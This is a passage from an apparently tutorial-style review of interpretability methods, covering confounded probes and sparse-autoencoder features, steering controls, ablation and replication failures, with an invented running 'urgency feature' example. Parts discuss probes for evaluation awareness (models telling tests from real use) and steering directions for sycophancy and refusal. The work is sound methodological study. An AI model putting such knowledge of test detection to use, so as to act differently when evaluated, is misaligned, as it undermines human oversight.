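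The result also depends on the test texts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a prompt set in which both harmful and benign prompts contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". On XSTest, probes in four models beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On prompts from other collections, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A probe can therefore beat a text-only classifier and still respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

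With only 12 pairs, the researcher can list the words that repeatedly appear on only one side and count how often the shorter sentence is the urgent one, without needing a classifier.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing ordinary texts with texts in which a model works through a problem step by step. The step-by-step texts also differ in phrasing, and often contain words like "wait" and "let's". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features follow the reasoning or the phrasing.

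They ran 22 configurations across six models, varying the layer, the reasoning dataset and the method of ranking features. For each configuration, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They usually ranked the features by pooled Cohen's *d* and kept the top 100. Every candidate needed a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of 0.01 or less, so chance does not plausibly explain the differences.

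Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, and used the one with the largest effect. The inserted tokens raised activation by a Cohen's *d* of at least 0.2 for 45% to 90% of the features in the 14 main configurations, and for 43% to 96% across all 22.

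These percentages include small effects. Only 23% to 66% of the features in the main configurations reached an effect size of 0.8, which is usually considered large, and at most 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models. Using the best of eight methods exaggerates the effects only slightly. With 500 texts on each side, noise would push an unaffected feature past 0.2 less than 1% of the time. A more serious weakness is that the comparison texts had nothing inserted, so some of the rise may come from disrupting the text. Inserting unrelated tokens into the comparison texts would have measured the effect of disruption.

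Ma and colleagues report that, in one configuration, the insertions raised the median activation from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts. The average rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts, but a few features with very large activations dominate these averages.

The features that didn't respond to inserted tokens went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

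- False positives were texts without reasoning that pushed the feature above half its highest activation on the reasoning texts.
- False negatives were paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts that left the feature below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three of each. It then classified the feature. It classified none of the 248 features it examined in the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature.

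One feature that was active on step-by-step solutions was also active on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately." Another was active on a calculation of how many stickers Jane has left, but not on a paraphrase that began "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic." Both counterexamples are debatable, because planning how to pack china is arguably reasoning, and the paraphrase describes the subtraction without carrying it out.

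The stopping rule also means that a search can show that errors exist but can't measure how common they are. If attempts are independent, a feature that responds correctly to 90% of the attempts of each kind still has about a 79% chance of producing three errors of each kind within ten rounds. However, 75% of the searches for which Ma and colleagues give figures ended within two rounds, which would happen with such a feature less than 1% of the time. The features they tested therefore made errors on much more than 10% of attempts, although they may make fewer errors on ordinary texts than on texts written to cause them.

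Few of the features carried over to a new topic. In six comparisons, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for maths problems were also in the top 100 for general questions. In a small experiment, steering with three features never improved the model's accuracy on either of two reasoning benchmarks, and lowered it by up to 24 percentage points.

### Why sparsity favors stable cues

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SAEs might pick up cues. It describes the activation on a reasoning text as

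*h* = *a v*₁ + *b g*,

where *v*₁ is the direction of a cue that all reasoning texts share, such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. Everything else about the reasoning is in *g*, which varies randomly from text to text over *k* − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The SAE chooses feature values *z* that minimize

‖*h* − *Wz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, where *W* has one column for each of the *k* directions. The second term penalizes the total size of the feature values.

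Because the directions are at right angles, the best solution treats each one separately. It shrinks every value by *λ*/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps *a* − *λ*/2. The rest of the reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, so most of its values fall below the threshold. The expected squared length that survives is at most

*b*² √(2/π) · e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, with *u* = *λ*√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*).

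Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *λ* is 0.5. The cue then keeps 75% of its strength. The rest of the reasoning keeps about 42% of its squared length if it varies over four directions, but only about 0.2% if it varies over 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

The theorem assumes that *g* averages to zero, which leaves the cue as the only thing reasoning texts have in common, so it doesn't show that the stable part has to be a word. If a model had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the same argument would favor a feature for that direction. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could learn a feature for a cue instead of for reasoning, but only experiments can show whether this happened. Ma and colleagues present it as a motivation for their tests, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

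### How strict the definition should be

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, it must not respond to typical reasoning phrases in text without reasoning, and it must remain stable across paraphrases of the reasoning.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a weaker standard for SAE features in general. A judge sees ten typical texts that strongly activate the feature. The feature passes if one concept best explains at least six of them and no surface rule is enough by itself.

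The weaker standard is reasonable for sorting or monitoring texts. If a feature finds 90% of the urgent messages in a company's inbox and rarely flags the others, its errors on contrived sentences hardly matter. The strict definition can also reject a feature for reasons unrelated to surface cues. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features of TopK SAEs can disappear when a text is reworded, because they narrowly miss the cut-off. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how people express reasoning, and that a feature might respond to both the wording and the reasoning.

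But *Beyond Token Scale* shows its judge only texts in which the feature is active, so the standard can't detect urgent messages that the feature misses. Users of a weaker standard should therefore say which texts they mean and report both false positives and misses on them. Low error rates would support the claim that feature 9,041 is a useful detector of urgent messages in a particular inbox, but not the claim that it represents urgency. If urgent messages in that inbox nearly always contain "today", a detector for the word would have almost the same error rates. Distinguishing a feature that represents urgency from one that detects "today" requires something close to the strict definition.

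### When the format is the cue

The layout of a whole text can also be a surface cue. The table gives fuller results from Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on exam questions and user requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups.

| Prompts | Format | Purpose | Standard probe says "evaluation" | Paired probe says "evaluation" |
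|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Casual | Evaluation | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | Casual | Ordinary use | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe sorted all four groups almost entirely by format. Devbunova had already matched the lengths of the exam questions and user requests. The probe still labelled about 0% of the requests as evaluation after they were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam layout. Length and formality therefore don't explain the result.

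Matching pairs on several properties doesn't help if the strongest surface cue remains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from 16 pairs matched on style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the evaluation prompts in those pairs explicitly mention things like benchmarks and tests, so a detector for such words would separate the pairs just as well.

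It is less clear what Devbunova's paired probe learned. The casual evaluation prompts are opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset, without any test question, so little in the text suggests a test. A probe that labels all of them correctly may be using the dataset's style, or the length of the prompts, which were shorter than the others. The possible overlap between training and test requests, mentioned earlier, adds to the doubt. Keeping an entire source of prompts out of training would be a better test.

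Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran a similar test, training difference-in-means probes on other pairs and testing them on Devbunova's prompts. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer but only 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over layers. The best-layer figures are inflated because the layer was chosen after seeing the results. So there may be some signal that doesn't depend on format, but it is much weaker than the paired probe's accuracy suggests.

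In their SAE results, a crossed design exposed a misleading feature. Feature 547 in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct had the largest mean difference in favor of evaluation prompts. Yet its mean activation was 1.0 to 2.7 in all three groups of benchmark-format prompts and 13.8 to 46.6 in all three groups of casual prompts, regardless of purpose.

Nayan and colleagues also present evidence that a probe can still work when the wording of prompts changes. In one model, rewrites that added the same fixed text to every prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But any words that distinguished the two classes were still in the prompts. The study also included paraphrased prompts, which would have been a stronger test, but the table of probe results omits them.

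### Adjusting for a cue or rewriting the pairs

Researchers can also keep the original texts and control for the cue by including it in a regression. This works only as well as they can measure the cue. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. The two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning temperature accounted for 40% of their variance and the rest was noise.

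If the confound explains the whole relationship, adjusting for it removes a share of the covariance equal to the reliability of the confound's measurement. Even with a reliability of 0.8, 20% of the covariance remains, which will be statistically significant in a large enough sample. In one set of examples with this reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 9% for 300 observations and 25% for 30,000, even though the relationships in the larger sample were weaker.

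Even an exact count of the word "today" is an unreliable measure of the confound if the real confound is any reference to the current day, including "tonight" and "this afternoon". The effect of a word may also depend on its position and the words around it, and an ordinary regression removes only a linear effect.

Small studies have an additional problem. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if only the urgent sentence in pair *i* contains "today" and 0 if neither sentence does. The regression is

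*d*ᵢ = *β* + *γc*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

and its estimate of the urgency effect *β* is simply the average difference in the pairs without "today". In the urgency study, seven pairs contain the word, so the estimate rests on the other five. If all 12 urgent sentences contained it, the regression couldn't estimate *β* at all.

Researchers sometimes regress the confound out of each input before training a classifier. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can add information about the confound instead of removing it. They shuffled the inputs in a dataset about bank customers so that nothing could predict the label, and a decision tree scored an AUROC of 0.48, about chance. After they regressed out a confound, the same kind of tree scored 0.99, because the regression had left tiny traces of the confound in the inputs. This was an extreme case because the confound was the label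 itself. Weaker confounds also leaked in some datasets, but a linear classifier didn't show the problem.

Adjustment is reasonable for a cue that the researcher can measure exactly, that is only slightly more common on one side, and that has a roughly linear effect. Token count may be such a cue. When a cue appears mostly on one side or takes many forms, rewriting the pairs is better. An interpretability researcher who needs an urgent sentence without "today" can write one. Brain researchers often can't rewrite their data this way. They can discard people until the groups match, but *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out that matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data from the strongest and weakest people.

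### Feature 9,041 and the word "today"

In the urgency study, feature 9,041 has a mean difference of 0.96 in the seven pairs with "today" and 0.10 in the five without it. The 95% confidence interval for the five pairs is −0.10 to 0.30, which is too wide to rule out a difference of 0.3, the smallest the researcher decided would matter.

The text-only check is discouraging because the word "today" identifies the urgent sentence almost as often as feature 9,041 does. Picking the sentence with "today", and guessing when neither has it, would be right in 9.5 of the 12 pairs on average. Picking the sentence with the higher feature value is right in 10.5, counting the tie as half. The shorter sentence is the urgent one in six pairs, so length doesn't help identify it.

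The researcher then writes new texts for the other checks, with these invented results:

| Check | Comparison | Mean change in feature 9,041 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue without the concept | "The museum is open today" against "The museum is open", and 19 similar pairs | +0.85 |
| Unrelated word | The same sentences with "here" instead of "today" | +0.04 |
| Concept without the cue | 20 urgent and calm pairs without "today", such as the rebuilt invoice pair | +0.06 |
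| Paraphrase without the cue | Urgent sentences with "before the office closes" instead of "today" | −0.90 |
| Paraphrase with the cue | The same sentences with "today" kept and the rest reworded | −0.05 |
| New format | 20 urgent and calm support tickets that all contain "today" | +0.03 |

The result for "here" shows that adding a word doesn't by itself raise the feature's activation. For the pairs that express urgency without "today", the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.16. This is entirely below 0.3, so the researcher should stop calling this "the urgency feature". If these pairs had also produced a large difference, the feature might have responded to both urgency and the word "today".

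Suppose "tonight" raises the "today" feature by 0.6 and "this morning" by 0.5, but "yesterday" and "tomorrow" raise it by only 0.1. The feature may then follow the concept of the current day rather than the word "today." To test this, the researcher would need sentences that refer to the current day without any of these words, such as "I have been awake since dawn."

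## Testing a direction by intervention

Feature 9,041 failed as an urgency feature, but the model may still represent urgency along a direction that no single SAE feature matches. To look for one, the researcher writes 40 new pairs in which "today" appears on both sides or on neither, and calculates their difference-in-means direction. If this direction separates urgent from calm texts in held-out pairs, the researcher next tests whether the model uses it.

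Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation during a run:

*h*′ = *h* + *cv*,

where *h* is the activation, *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *c* is the dose. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

Either intervention can show that the model uses a direction, but a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. The researcher therefore needs controls that separate the effect of this direction from the effect of disturbing the model.

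### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature that detects a concept in the input often fails to produce it in the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature from a later layer showed no sign of detecting hair-related words, but steering with it produced fluent text about a girl's hair. Across 6,800 randomly chosen features, few both detected and produced their words well. Steering with feature 9,041 might likewise make the model continue as if the preceding word were "today".

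Arad and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the output. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the published scores for SAE steering were 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at another, and their selected features scored 0.55 and 0.47. Their own run without selection scored 0.29 and 0.39, so at the second layer most of the gain over the published score came from other differences in the set-up.

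Guo and colleagues explain why activation statistics can't settle what an intervention will do. Let *H* be the activation, *F*(*H*) an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(*H*) the change that the researcher makes. For a small change, the average effect is

*α* = E[Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)],

where the gradient ∇*F*(*H*) gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation, and E is the average over prompts. Correlations, mean differences and probes use only the activations and outputs that occur on real prompts. An intervention usually moves the activation somewhere that none of those prompts put it. Two models could agree on every observed prompt and still respond to the same push in opposite ways.

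Suppose two coordinates of the activation are equal on every natural prompt, and the later layers use only the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect on the output.

Small samples make this problem worse. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so the activations in each group could vary along at most ten directions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside those ten. However, anyone with access to the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt.

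They tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE, using tasks such as naming a country's language. For features selected by a statistical importance test, the gradient-based effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% of what a linear probe implied. When they ablated features one at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of 91% to 97% of the nonzero effects, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

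The probe seems worse than a coin toss because a prediction of zero effect counted as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for features that were active only at earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

Gradients have limits too, because they describe small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at a strength scaled to each feature's highest observed activation, the gradient nearly always gave the right sign. At five times that strength, its prediction was badly off for most features. Researchers can therefore use gradients to choose candidates with little compute, but they have to run strong steering before making claims about it.

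### Matching the strength of the push

The usual control is a random direction of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control when steering Gemma 2 9B towards analogies. Random vectors left the model's main score at about 3.22 at every steering strength, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

Two pushes of equal length can still disturb a model very differently, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. If the tested direction is one that the model is sensitive to, random directions of the same length are too gentle and easy to beat. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts:

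*κ* = E[KL(*p* ‖ *p*′)].

Here *p* and *p*′ are the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. For small pushes,

*κ* ≈ ½*c*² *v*ᵀ*Gv*,

where *G* describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. If *v*ᵀ*Gv* is nine times as large for one direction as for another, equal doses disturb the predictions nine times as much, and a fair comparison gives the first direction a third of the dose.

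This measure counts intended changes as well as damage. If a direction makes every answer more urgent, that change counts toward its allowance. The researcher can limit this by measuring *κ* on prompts where urgency hardly matters, such as requests for definitions.

Comparisons between models also need matched doses. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer when every model got the same raw dose, but that dose was 12% of the activation's length in some models and up to 27% in others. After scaling the dose to the activation and choosing the layer and dose using other concepts, they found no significant trend. This is only weak evidence that size doesn't affect how easily a model is steered, because the estimated slope was still positive and its confidence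 interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73.

Testing a single dose can mislead even within one model. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the intended trait became stronger up to a moderate dose and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a similar curve for a simplified model. As the dose rises, most words related to the concept become more probable, then less probable as a few words take most of the probability. The peak comes at a different dose for each prompt. Tests on 11 language models supported the theory, although it assumes that each word belongs to exactly one concept.

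The random directions need a dose curve too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots its steering results next to those of ten random vectors at each dose and excludes doses at which the text became incoherent.

### Three families of comparison directions

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, which means less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They built it from 128 pairs and compared it with 320 directions from each of three families, all matched on *κ*:

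- Isotropic directions point anywhere in the activation space with equal probability: *v* = *z*/‖*z*‖, where the coordinates of *z* are independent normal random numbers.
- Subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most: *v* = *Ua*/‖*Ua*‖, where the columns of *U* are those eight directions and *a* contains eight random numbers.
- Sign-randomized directions come from the original pairs after random swaps of their two sides: *v* = (1/*n*) Σ *ε*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the activation difference of pair *i* and each *ε*ᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

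The real direction raised the score for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the real one | Corrected p-value | Middle 90% of cosines with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | −0.55 to 0.57 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | −0.87 to 0.88 |

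The isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, so about a quarter of the real direction's effect could come from simply disturbing the model. The real direction had a larger effect than the first two families at the 0.01 cut-off Luo and colleagues set in advance, but it did not pass that cut-off against the third.

The last column complicates that failure. Random swaps cancel most of the average difference, but scaling the result up to the same *κ* restores its strength, including any part that still points along the real direction. Let *u* be the real direction. The part of a sign-randomized vector along *u* typically has size rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square over pairs, and the whole vector has length of about rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖)/√*n*. The √*n* cancels, so the cosine between the two directions has a typical size of

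*A* = rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*) / rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖).

For this direction *A* is 0.61, close to the measured 0.58, and more pairs wouldn't necessarily lower it. If every pair difference pointed exactly the same way, *A* would be 1. About half the sign-randomized directions would equal the real direction and the rest would be its reverse, so the real direction could never pass the test. A very consistent direction is therefore the hardest to test this way. The sign-flip test on mean differences avoids this problem because it doesn't rescale the sign-randomized results.

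All four directions that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues noticed this leftover alignment only after the test and kept the negative result. They recommend reporting *A* and the cosines alongside the p-value. In a later study with a slightly different third family, directions for switching from English to French did pass a test this strict in two models.

Among all 960 comparison directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. At a cosine near −0.9, the effect reversed to −80%. The direction clearly matters, but many others work almost as well, so an effect doesn't identify a direction precisely. If the total variance were 20 times the squared signal, as assumed earlier, the urgency direction from 40 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.82 with the true one. It might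 steer almost as well despite being 35 degrees away.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that behaviour alone can never single out one steering vector, because adding a component that doesn't affect later layers gives a different vector with the same effect, at least for small interventions. Their experiments support this less well than their mathematics does. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors that they hadn't scaled to length 1. If a steering vector had length 20, the addition would turn it by less than three degrees, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising. They also report similar results from two nearly opposite vectors, but this could happen if neither had much effect.

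### What the average hides

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering with the same model and 36 datasets that Braun used to measure how stable directions are. They built each direction from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the intended behaviour. For each test question, they measured how much steering raised that answer's score relative to the other's.

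The average effect was positive, but steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, and 50% is the share expected from a direction with no systematic effect. Some of these shifts were probably too small to change the answer.

A mean effect doesn't show how often an intervention moves the score the wrong way. Suppose adding the urgency direction raises a score by 0.5 on average, and the effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1.2. With 500 prompts, the mean is more than nine standard errors from zero. But if the effects are normally distributed, the intervention lowers the score on 34% of prompts. Testing more prompts would make the estimate of the mean more precise, but it wouldn't reduce that percentage.

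The direction in *SteerCheck* had the same weakness. Its mean effect was 4.23, but the seventh-lowest of its 128 individual effects was −1.5.

Braun and colleagues found more wrong-way shifts in datasets whose pair differences were less aligned. A researcher can check for this warning sign before steering by calculating the cosine between each pair difference and the average difference. Braun and colleagues suggest that steering is unreliable when no single direction captures well how the model represents a behaviour. Badly matched pairs would also make the differences less aligned, so low alignment alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

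### Whether the intended outcome changed

Steering can have a consistent effect without acting on the intended concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. With the original letters, steering shifted the score towards the target by 4.63. With five other assignments, the shift towards the target's old letter was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards its meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so most of the original effect had followed the letter. On a dataset of moral judgments, steering mainly followed the meaning, so researchers have to check each case.

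A direction can also affect multiple-choice scores and written answers differently. When Gao and colleagues retested published directions for Llama 2, the refusal direction strongly raised the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusals in written answers, while the sycophancy direction did the opposite.

Luo and colleagues found another kind of wrong outcome when they tested steering on prompts in which the user was right. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one such prompt and one in which the user was wrong. They tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user in all four combinations, but in three of them it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. The direction seems to have made the model contradict people whether or not they were wrong.

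In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) sort such side effects into three groups: damage to fluency and general abilities, changes in closely related behaviour, and changes in that related behaviour under unusual conditions. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included checks for the first group, two covered the second at least in part, and none covered the third. The omission matters because, in their own tests, steering a model to rely on a supplied text instead of its memory preserved its fluency and its ability to answer without a text, but made it easier to mislead with irrelevant texts.

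### Why ablating one direction doesn't test necessity

Ablating the urgency direction can leave a model's answers unchanged even when the model needs information about urgency. Jiang (2026) shows why in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose an activation stores the same fact *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). If later layers use the second copy, the model's answers don't change, although the model may depend entirely on the fact. If they use the first copy, performance collapses even though the activation still contains the fact.

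Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on simple tasks. In one task, the network tracked how deeply brackets were nested. Ablating one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe trained on the ablated activations still decoded the depth perfectly. In two other tasks, tracking whether a count was odd or even and tracking a sequence of permutations, ablating one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%.

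Jiang then removed one probe direction after another, training a new probe each time, until the probes fell to chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The networks did depend on the information the probes decoded, although ablating a single direction had not shown this.

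The random control is essential here too. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions lowered performance by 31% to 64%, so Jiang compared the results at 32 directions instead. The stricter method is also limited because many probes were still above chance after 100 removals, and a network may store information in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't detect.

The urgency study is too small for this method because, with 80 sentences and 2,304 dimensions, each new probe direction would mostly be noise. The researcher can still check whether a new probe separates urgent from calm texts after the ablation. If it does, the ablation provides no evidence about whether the model needs information about urgency.

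### A minimum test for the urgency direction

The researcher fixes the direction, the layer and the main dose before running the test, choosing the layer and dose with a few prompts that are not used in the test.

| Part of the test | Plan | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | 100 neutral messages on different topics, each followed by "You should reply" | The effect appears only on topics from the original pairs |
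| Main outcome | Log-probability of "immediately" minus that of "eventually" | Freely written answers don't become more urgent |
| Random directions | 99 isotropic directions with the same *κ* | Five or more do at least as well, which gives a p-value of at least 0.06 |
| Dose curve | Half, full and double the main dose, forwards and in reverse | Reversing the direction doesn't reverse the effect, or the effect appears only when the text breaks down |
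| Unrelated outcome | Accuracy on simple arithmetic | Accuracy falls more than with random directions |
| Effects per prompt | All 100 effects in one plot, with the share that moved the wrong way | The share is close to half |

Running all 100 directions at six doses on 100 prompts takes 60,000 single-token predictions, which is a modest job for a small model. Generating the freely written answers takes longer, but the researcher needs them only for the urgency direction and a few random directions. Raters should judge the urgency of these answers without knowing which ones were steered.

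If an intervention moves the output in the wrong direction on one third of 100 prompts, the margin of error on that share is about nine percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish the share from one half, but 20 prompts would be too few.

Sham pairs can provide a further comparison. A direction from the "lawyers" and "bankers" pairs comes from the same procedure as the urgency direction but, unlike sign-randomized directions, has no built-in tendency to align with it. If steering towards "lawyers" also makes "immediately" more likely, the effect isn't specific to urgency.

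The researcher should also measure a property that often accompanies urgency, such as bad news, as in the invoice pair. One measure of bad news is the log-probability of "unfortunately" minus that of "fortunately". If "unfortunately" rises as much as "immediately", the direction may represent bad news instead of urgency. The researcher can then write pairs in which the urgent side is good news, such as a prize that the winner has ten minutes to claim, and recalculate the direction.

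## Published findings that failed or changed on repetition

The claim about feature 9,041 failed when the researcher tried new sentences. Several published findings have changed in a similar way when repeated, and others have held up. People call all these repetitions "replications", although they test different things.

| What the repetition changes | Example in the urgency study | What a different result suggests |
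|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run the same 12 pairs through the same code | An error in the code, the data or the write-up |
| The texts | Write 12 new pairs for the same model | The result depended on the original texts |
| The model | Run the pairs through another model with its own SAE | The result depended on the original model or SAE |

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting the reported results again, from generalizability to new data, models and tasks.

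Most disputes involve more than one of these kinds. A team that tests a finding on a newer model usually has to rewrite the prompts, find another SAE and pick a new layer, so a different result has several possible causes. For example, the studies that found opposite trends in evaluation awareness used different models and prompts.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT and read the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. When they used 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia instead, the top sentences described dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

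Nobody had published the claim about songs, so there were no original authors to reply. The test is unusually well controlled because it changed only the texts and kept the same model, neuron and method.

To find out how common the problem was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a random draw or the top ten for a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons and 82% of 33 random directions, but for only 14% of 29 randomly drawn sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

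Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore have something in common, but what they share depends on the dataset.

Some patterns carried over between the datasets. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation increased, in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences. If the two datasets were unrelated, this would happen for about 3.1% of pairs.

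Testing on a second dataset would have exposed the mistake about songs immediately, and comparing the neuron with random directions would have shown that a readable pattern doesn't make a neuron special. The same weakness later appeared in work on SAEs, where automatic explanations of features scored about as well for a large random network as for a trained one.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read what a model knows from its activations without supplying any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If *s* is the probability for the "Yes" text and *t* the probability for the "No" text, training minimizes the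 sum over all questions of

(*s* − (1 − *t*))² + min(*s*, *t*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers.

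Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, pointed out that the formula doesn't single out truth. It gives zero both for *s* = 1 and *t* = 0 and for *s* = 0 and *t* = 1, so a probe that chose the first option for every question about animals and the second for all others would score perfectly. The same is true of any other way of dividing the questions in two. This proves that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. The practical question was therefore which probe training finds.

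The main experiments used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that Burns and colleagues had also used. With ordinary prompts, CCS classified the reviews accurately, as in the original study. When the word "Banana" was added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Of the 50 probes trained, which differed only in their random starting values, a substantial number now separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

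Matching within pairs didn't prevent this, even though both texts in a pair ended in the same extra word. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the word's own contribution, but not its interaction with the words that differ. Here, changing "positive" to "negative" evidently had a different effect before "Banana" than before "Shed". A cue that varies only between pairs can therefore still dominate the results of a method that picks out whatever varies most.

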